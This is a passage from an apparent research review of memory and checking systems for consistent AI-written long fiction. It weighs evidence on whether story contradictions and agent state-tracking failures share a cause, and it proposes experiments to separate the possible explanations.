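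Saifullah and colleagues tested the record with 176 questions about five serial novels. Each question required facts from at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question using only the material it received.

| Material supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full text of the chapters with the answer | 100% |
| Entries from the record, chosen for the question | 89.8% |
| All chapters so far | 85.2% |
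| Facts from Graphiti, chosen for the question | 57.4% |
| The start of the record, without any selection | 35.8% |

The difference between selected entries and all the chapters could be due to chance, which fits the result for NarraWorld. The difference from Graphiti is large, but the questions were about exactly the kinds of information the new record stores. On 576 questions about public-domain books, the scores were closer, at 62.5% and 51.6%.

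The last row shows that a good record helps little if the right entries don't reach the model. The whole record was typically about 57,000 tokens long, but the model received only about the first 3,000, which covered roughly the first three chapters. In 83% of the cases where this version failed and the selected entries succeeded, the answer was in the part the model didn't receive.

Accuracy did not fall when Saifullah and colleagues removed the labels for the type of entry. The benefit seems to come from dividing the story into small facts and choosing the relevant ones. The study tested only question answering, so we don't yet know whether the record also makes new chapters more consistent.

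### Checking each scene before it counts

NstAgent accepts whatever the model enters in its record. ConWriter, the system that Li, Yang and colleagues built, checks each scene first. Before the model writes a scene, it lists conditions of three kinds. For the scene with the coat, they might be:

- **Before:** Nora has the coat, the letter is in its pocket, and Paul is upstairs.
- **After:** Ruth has both the coat and the letter.
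- **Forbidden:** Paul sees Ruth leave with the coat.

These resemble the preconditions and effects in Riedl and Young's planner, but here a language model writes new conditions for every scene and no one has to prepare a library of actions. The "before" conditions must agree with the record. Once the model has drafted the scene, ConWriter adds up the violations:

$$V=V_{\text{before}}+V_{\text{after}}+V_{\text{forbidden}}+V_{\text{general}}$$

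The last term covers more general problems with the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. ConWriter accepts the scene only if no serious violation remains. Suppose the draft includes the sentence "Paul watched from the landing as Ruth buttoned the coat." The model rewrites only that sentence and checks the result. If its repairs keep failing, ConWriter rejects the scene and doesn't add it to the record.

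Each cell in the next table gives the error density for direct writing, then for ConWriter.

| Minimum length in words | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.17, 0.04 | 1.07, 0.13 | 0, 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.41, 0.07 | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.05 |
| 12,000 | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.03 |

ConWriter was better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. But each setting had only 20 stories, so the individual differences reflect a small number of errors. For the longest stories, DeepSeek's scores correspond to about 16 reported errors with direct writing and eight with ConWriter. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference is about one error.

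Li, Yang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek and a minimum story length of 3,000 words. Error density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing part of the record, and to 0.68 without the checks on each scene. The stories also became about twice as long, as they did when the team removed the extra checks on uncertain passages.

Repairs can fail even with a strong model. With GPT-5, ConWriter reduced error density from 0.31 to 0.07 in the shortest stories, but it could not reliably finish the longer ones. GPT-5 sometimes left the listed errors in place, or fixed them but no longer met the required length.

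ConWriter's scores may also exaggerate its benefit because its checker looks for the same general categories of error as the benchmark's judge. Suppose a story has ten contradictions, the checker and the judge can each find six, and ConWriter removes the six its checker finds. If the judge can find only those same six, it will report none, although four remain. If their detections are independent, the judge will report an average of 2.4 of the remaining four. ConWriter removes 60% of the contradictions in both cases, but the judge would measure a 100% reduction in the first. Human readers, or a judge with a very different method, could show how much the checker and the judge overlap.

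### MAGNET's shared world state

In MAGNET, the system that Ho and colleagues describe, a separate agent plays each character, and all the agents share one record of the world. Each agent proposes an action. Another language model, the critic, checks the action against the character's description, the story's current goal and the record. It may prompt the agent for a better action, and it lists the changes the action would make to the world. A narrator then chooses among the actions and writes a paragraph, and software adds only the chosen actions' changes to the record.

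Suppose Nora's agent proposes giving Ruth the coat, while Paul's agent proposes taking the letter out of it first. The narrator can use one action and ignore the other, and the unused action does not change the record. But changes to the record come from the proposed action, not the finished paragraph. If the narrator chose Nora's action and then had Ruth refuse the coat, the record would still show that Ruth has it.

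Ho and colleagues had two language models act as editors and list criticisms of five 20-page stories. The models listed an average of 84 criticisms per story for the full system and 117 when the record wasn't updated. Most of the difference came from criticisms that weren't about contradictions.

| Level of criticism | Full system | Without record updates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story (logic, themes, character arcs) | 16.5 | 20.5 |
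| Chapters (progress, openings and endings, whether the chapter is needed) | 48.2 | 78.0 |
| Sentences (rhythm, clarity, variety) | 19.3 | 18.4 |

Logical consistency is in the first row, where the difference is small compared with the variation between stories. The record seems to have helped the plot progress from chapter to chapter more than it helped prevent contradictions.

In *Remember Me*, Tan, Campanell and colleagues also measured how many characters returned, rather than contradictions. Their system added characters, places, objects and relationships to a graph after each chapter, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the next chapter from the graph and the earlier text. On average, later chapters included 69% of the characters from chapter 1, compared with 62% in stories written without the system. A record can evidently affect which characters return, but a dead character who came back without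 explanation would also improve this score.

### Wrong and missing entries

Wan and Chen looked for a story in which NstAgent did especially badly compared with the summary. They found a 10,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna in which Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the first chapter. Four chapters later, the model called him Bishop Haldane, then entered that name in the record and used it for the rest of the story. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and six in the version written from a summary.

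GPT-5.6 Luna could have searched for the bishop's original name, but it almost never ran a search. It also seldom used the tool for correcting earlier text. Wan and Chen suggest checking new entries against the chapters they come from. That would catch an entry that doesn't match its chapter, but "Haldane" did match what the model had just written. To catch this mistake, the system would also have to compare the new name with the opening chapter.

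ConWriter could catch the new name before accepting the scene if its record included the old one. But if the record already had the bishop's name wrong, the check could flag the correct name as an error, and the repair would then replace it with the wrong one.

Missing entries are harder to notice, because there is nothing to compare. The model has to predict which events will matter later, and the plot in chapter 30 may depend on a detail that seemed trivial in chapter 3. NstAgent also replaces a character's whole description at each update. If the new description leaves out a scar, the scar disappears from the record, just as it might from a summary. The earlier chapters still mention it, but the model will find it only if it searches them.

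### Cost

Keeping a record can cost about the same as using summaries. A 100,000-word novel written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 using NstAgent and $1.39 using summaries. NstAgent sent far more text to the model, but the provider charges very little for text it has recently processed. Without that discount, the novel would have cost $2.28. For a 10,000-word story, writing directly is still much cheaper, at $0.02 compared with $0.17 for NstAgent.

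Systems with more models and checks can cost far more to run. MAGNET costs about $30 for a 100-page story of 50,000 to 60,000 words. In a test on five stories per model, ConWriter used about three times as many tokens as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, eight times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. Li, Yang and colleagues did not compare ConWriter with a direct writer that used the same number of tokens by rereading and revising its own draft, so some of ConWriter's advantage may come from the extra computation.

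## Whether the two kinds of failure share a cause

The same model can write a contradictory story and, working as an agent, lose track of its files. That doesn't show that one cause lies behind both. The argument for a shared cause needs four premises:

1. Many contradictions in stories concern facts that are still in the model's context.
2. The model makes them because it fails to track those facts, not because it treats the detail as still open, draws an unlikely word or puts style first.
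3. State drift in agents takes the same form.
4. When one model makes errors of the same form in two settings, the same internal process produces both.

Someone who gave each of the four premises an independent 80% chance of being true could give the whole argument only a 41% chance of succeeding ($0.8^4$). The conclusion could still be true even if the argument failed.

### Facts still in the context

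When a model writes a story in one response, every earlier sentence is in its context. Wan and Chen had models write stories this way, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The stories averaged about 9,400 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9,700 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the judge still flagged eight or nine contradictions per 10,000 words. Some of these must be false alarms, but human readers also found contradictions in stories that GPT-5 wrote with the full text in its context. The premise therefore holds for stories of this kind.

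It doesn't hold for stories that a model writes from summaries. When Dr Vale's birth year changed from 1961 to 1963, the chapter with the original year was no longer in the prompt. An agent missing that text would have had a retrieval failure, not state drift. But DeepSeek's 10,000-word stories had almost the same error density with a summary as with the full text, so missing text is unlikely to be the main cause of errors at that length.

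### Other ways to contradict a known fact

A model could have a fact in its context, be able to report it, and still contradict it. One possible reason is that it treats the detail as undecided. Thirty pages after the story gives the colour of Dorian's eyes, the model may generate a new colour as if none had been given.

That can't explain every contradiction. In WSE-bench, each story starts from a fixed description of the characters and their relationships, which the model did not invent. Chen and colleagues found that conflicts about identity and relationships tended to appear early and contradict this description, while conflicts about a character's condition or the state of the world more often came later and contradicted the model's own text.

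Another possibility is bad luck in drawing words. The software that picks each token has a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software picks tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Suppose that whenever the story mentions Dorian's eyes, the model gives "blue" a probability of 98% and "emerald" 2%. Over 40 mentions, the chance of at least one "emerald" is 55% at a temperature of 1, and 14% at 0.7, the setting Wan and Chen used for NstAgent. At 0, "emerald" never appears. So a model could track the colour well and still contradict itself.

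In tests closer to agent work, random sampling is not the main cause of errors. Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for StateMemBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed most of the questions. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on their running totals declined in much the same way at different temperatures. Combining several parallel answers also did not improve accuracy as much as using a larger model, though it might have if the errors were independent. Measuring error density in stories generated at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 would show how much sampling contributes to errors in stories.

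A model may also choose a wrong detail because it suits the sentence or the genre, as when the narrator in NCP-Bench used a famous line from *Raiders of the Lost Ark* too early. This explanation is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that style errors hardly ever accompany factual ones, because a model that put style before facts would make factual errors while keeping its style consistent.

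Drożdż and Heilbron provide better evidence on whether familiar associations override the facts. In some of their short narratives, they replaced the objects with made-up words or with things that did not belong in the scene. The models still located these objects reliably, so they were not just relying on where such objects usually go. But the test did not include a wrong answer that would have made a better story.

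Nobody has ruled out these rival explanations for stories. That makes failed tracking the least secure of the four premises.

### Whether agents fail in the same way

StateMemBench separates several ways in which a model can end up with the wrong value. The table pairs them with invented examples from fiction.

| Type | What goes wrong | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A fact changes, but the model keeps an earlier value that the text stated more prominently | Nora moves the letter to her coat, then takes it out of the desk |
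| Salience | Nothing changes, but a value that the text mentions more often displaces the right one | A visitor, Robert Wilson, appears in every scene, and his name ends up on the patient's identity card |
| Sequence | One fact changes, but the model does not recalculate another that depends on it | Two of six bandits die, and the cook still serves six |
| Anti-trap | A fact should stay the same, but the model discards it | Ruth turns down the coat, then wears it home |

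All four can happen in fiction, which supports the comparison. But the most common contradictions in stories fit it badly. Dorian's eyes were never emerald, so the description of them as emerald is not outdated. In Wan and Chen's single-response stories, errors like this far outnumbered failures to update.

The errors also tend to go in opposite directions. Models in Fan and colleagues' benchmark mostly keep a value for too long, while models writing fiction often replace one they should have kept. Almost every system in the benchmark did well on the anti-trap questions, where the right answer was to keep the old value. But models answering questions about novels also lost facts that the text had not changed. A wider definition of drift would include those errors, but it would make the shared form less specific.

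Drift may have several causes. When judges had to say why the wrong value had appeared instead of the correct one, their agreement was close to chance. Many agent failures are also not drift. Most failures in Thinkingbox, the simulated office, were tool-usage errors, and stories have no equivalent of a badly formed command.

The premise therefore holds for a minority of story contradictions, mainly those about changes in place, possession or quantity, and for some agent failures.

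### From the same form to the same process

The best reason to expect a shared process is that models seem to gather facts only when a question requires them. Tang and colleagues saw this in the boxes task and suggest that models tend to compute only what their current goal requires. Models may therefore leave much of the world untracked until a question is asked.

A writer seldom stops to ask where an object is. Suppose a sentence begins "Paul took the letter from the". The model can now look up where the letter is, but the letter is at Ruth's house and Paul is elsewhere, so the sentence already contradicts the story. To avoid this, the model needed to check where the letter was before mentioning it. An agent has the same difficulty if it decides to open a report that it deleted ten steps ago. Finding the right folder is easier, because the agent can look it up after typing the command and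 before typing the path.

But the lack of a question can't be the whole explanation, because models also get most of the explicit questions in StateMemBench wrong. The largest models in Drożdż and Heilbron's study were almost perfect when asked about a few objects, so a question seems to be enough only when the scene is simple.

Models may also anticipate what they are about to write. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". They divided the stories into events and, at the end of an event, used probes to predict what kind would come next: a change in a character's mind, in a relationship or in the outside world. The probes predicted events at least four ahead better than simple guessing did. They also beat predictors that used only the text so far, but just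 for the next event.

So the vectors hold some information about a scene before its first word, which a model could in principle use to gather the relevant facts early. But a signal that something in the outside world will change is much vaguer than a signal that Paul will reach for the letter, and Jung and colleagues did not test whether the models had the current facts ready.

The other main support for a shared process is that state records help in both settings. Fan and colleagues tested six memory and search systems with two models. On StateMemBench, listing the successive values of each fact raised scores by 15 to 32 percentage points over general notes of the same length. Wan and Chen's stories also had more contradictions without a state record.

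But NstAgent's prompts leave out the earlier chapters, so its record also supplies information missing from the prompt. In WSE-bench, where the full story stayed in the context, a record made no clear difference to the strongest models and lowered the Qwen models' consistency score by 5.6 points, although most of the Qwen models had plenty of room to improve. So a record did not help in the story test that most resembles state drift, perhaps because nothing made the narrator check new passages against it.

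Even a remedy that worked equally well in both settings would be weak evidence of a common cause. For example, writing down a phone number helps both someone who would have forgotten it and someone who misheard it, because the speaker can correct the written number.

### Differences between the settings

Agents get error messages that a model writing a story doesn't. The facts also come from different sources, since a folder has a location regardless of what the agent writes, but a character's eye colour exists only because the model chose it.

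An agent can also reason before every command, while a model that writes a story in one response usually reasons only once, before writing several thousand words. Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, so an agent may have a protection that a model writing a story lacks. In that case, the same weakness could produce very different error rates in the two kinds of work, and comparing those rates would not show whether the failures share a cause.

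Tang and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to infer a model's internal mechanisms from its behaviour. "The peach is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1" both link an object to a box. For each kind of sentence, Tang and colleagues identified four groups of attention units that process it in CodeLlama 13B. Two of the groups overlapped substantially between the two kinds of sentence, and the other two had almost no overlap.

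Yet when they swapped units between the two kinds of sentence, the groups that do the linking were largely interchangeable. The model also used the same part of the vector to pass on an object's position in both kinds of sentence. If a model uses partly different units for two kinds of sentence in one short task, it may well do so for a novel and a file system.

### From boxes to novels

Nobody has shown that the mechanism in the boxes task operates while a model writes a novel. The connection is an inference, and the most relevant studies each leave part of it unproven.

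Liu moved from boxes to simple stories, some as long as 320 sentences. The decoder that combined people's places with who held each object got every object's location right after every sentence in 83% of the stories. When Liu trained a similar decoder directly on the objects' locations, without the rule that objects travel with their holders, its accuracy at each step was only 51.5%. The first decoder therefore did some of the tracking. The model also only read stories that a program had written.

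Drożdż and Heilbron's narratives read more naturally but contain at most four objects. Jung and colleagues examined models during free writing, but they probed for kinds of event, not for facts such as a letter's location. No published study appears to have probed a model for the current state of the story's world while it was writing, then compared correct passages with contradictory ones.

### The missing comparisons across models

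There also appears to be no study that correlates models' story consistency with their scores on agent or state-tracking tests. Published results allow only a rough comparison:

| Model | Numbers added with at least 80% accuracy | Story error density |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (addition), 4.5 (stories) | 432 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.305 |

GPT-5 ranks first on both tests, but the other two models swap ranks. The comparison covers only three models and involves two versions of Claude, so it isn't evidence for or against a shared cause.

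The effect of model size counts slightly against a shared weakness. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, larger models kept a running total for more turns, and in Drożdż and Heilbron's tests, the Pythia models improved from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. In WSE-bench, larger Qwen2.5 models produced much more of the planned story but were not reliably more consistent. This evidence is weak because the tests used different model families, and the smallest Qwen models stopped too early to give stable consistency scores.

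A proper correlation would have to allow for general ability, since a better model tends to do better at everything. If $S$ is story consistency, $A$ is agent performance and $G$ is a general score, the partial correlation is

$$r_{SA\cdot G}=\frac{r_{SA}-r_{SG}\,r_{AG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SG}^2)(1-r_{AG}^2)}}$$

If story and agent scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.75 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only about 0.09.

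Studies of training could provide stronger evidence, because they change a model directly. If training a model to track files also made its stories more consistent, the two skills would probably have something in common. No published study appears to have tested this. Wan and Chen trained a small model to write more consistent chapters and keep a better record, but they measured the effect on stories, not on agent tasks.

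### Three possible conclusions

The claim that the two kinds of failure share a cause can mean three things. The weakest is that both tasks require a model to work out what is true now from an account of what has happened. This is well supported for facts that change, such as the location of a letter or a file. It would be true even if the model used unrelated methods for the two tasks.

A stronger conclusion is that both kinds of failure come from the same weakness. If so, a model unusually prone to one kind would tend to be prone to the other, and training it to avoid one should also reduce the other. A shared weakness is plausible when a model fails to update a fact, though the evidence is indirect. It is less plausible when a model changes a character's eye colour.

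The strongest claim would be that the same circuit, a connected set of units inside the model, tracks both the letter and the file and fails in the same way on each. There is no direct evidence for this. Separate circuits could have the same weakness, since training might leave a model with several that all become less reliable over long texts.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could write pairs of texts with the same sequence of changes. The story could follow Nora's letter from the desk to her coat to Ruth's house. In the agent's log, a report goes into a folder called Drafts, then into one called Trip, and the agent moves Trip to another drive. Each text would continue with unrelated events for several thousand words. The story would then reach "Nora went to fetch the letter from", and the log would reach a command to open the report. At that point, the researchers would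 measure

$$m=\ln\frac{p(\text{current place})}{p(\text{outdated place})}$$

A positive $m$ means that the model gives the current place a higher probability than the outdated one. If the current place has a probability of 30% and the outdated one 10%, $m$ is about 1.1. Using probabilities removes the randomness of sampling and shows when the model's preference for the current place weakens, before this produces an error.

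To find out why the story goes wrong, researchers could change one thing at a time. They could pause the story and ask a separate copy of the model where the letter is, set the temperature to 0, or insert a reminder just before the sentence.

| Cause of the error | Answer when asked | At temperature 0 | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tracking | Wrong | Error remains | Error disappears |
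| No question to prompt a lookup | Right | Error remains | Error disappears |
| Unlucky draw | Right | Error disappears | Error becomes somewhat rarer |
| Preference for a familiar or stylish phrase | Right | Error remains | Error often remains |

Researchers would supply the opening facts in half of the stories and let the model invent them in the other half. If errors were common only with invented facts, the model would probably be treating its own choices as still open to change. Researchers would also stop some stories earlier, at "Nora wanted the letter back", and have the model write the whole scene. More errors in those stories would suggest that the model commits to an action before looking up the facts.

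A second set of tests would compare the stories with the logs:

| Test | Same task structure only | Same weakness | Same circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across many models, adjusted for general ability | None | Positive | Positive |
| Training on logs in which files move | Only the logs improve | Both improve | Both improve |
| Switching off the units that track files | The story's $m$ stays the same | The story's $m$ may stay the same | The story's $m$ falls too |
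| Copying the internal mark for "second place" from a log into a story | No effect | Probably no effect | The letter moves to the story's second place |

The training test needs a comparison group trained on logs of the same length in which nothing moves. Otherwise, a general improvement from extra training could look like better tracking. Switching off units also needs a control, because damage to any part of a model can make its writing worse.

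A successful probe doesn't prove that researchers have found something the model uses. Jung and colleagues shifted OLMo's internal activity to change how many events involved relationships. At a moderate strength, a shift in one direction raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points and the opposite shift lowered it by 24, but a random shift of the same size also lowered it. Gemma's vectors predicted these events well, but shifting its activity in either direction didn't control them as intended.

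A negative result from switching off units would not be enough to answer the question, since different units can do the same job. Researchers would also have to swap units between the two tasks, as Tang and colleagues did within the boxes task. All the internal tests require models with freely available weights, which excludes many of the models that write best.

Researchers could also test for self-conditioning in both settings. In the story, they could plant contradictions about minor characters in the early chapters, much as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals, and measure $m$ for the letter. If $m$ fell both there and in a log with unrelated mistakes, and reasoning before each passage or command restored it in both, the two settings would share at least this weakness.

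The two kinds of failure may share a cause for some kinds of fact but not others. If training on logs helped a model keep track of the letter but not remember the colour of Dorian's eyes, then updating would be the shared weakness, and contradictions about fixed facts, which are the larger group, would need another explanation.
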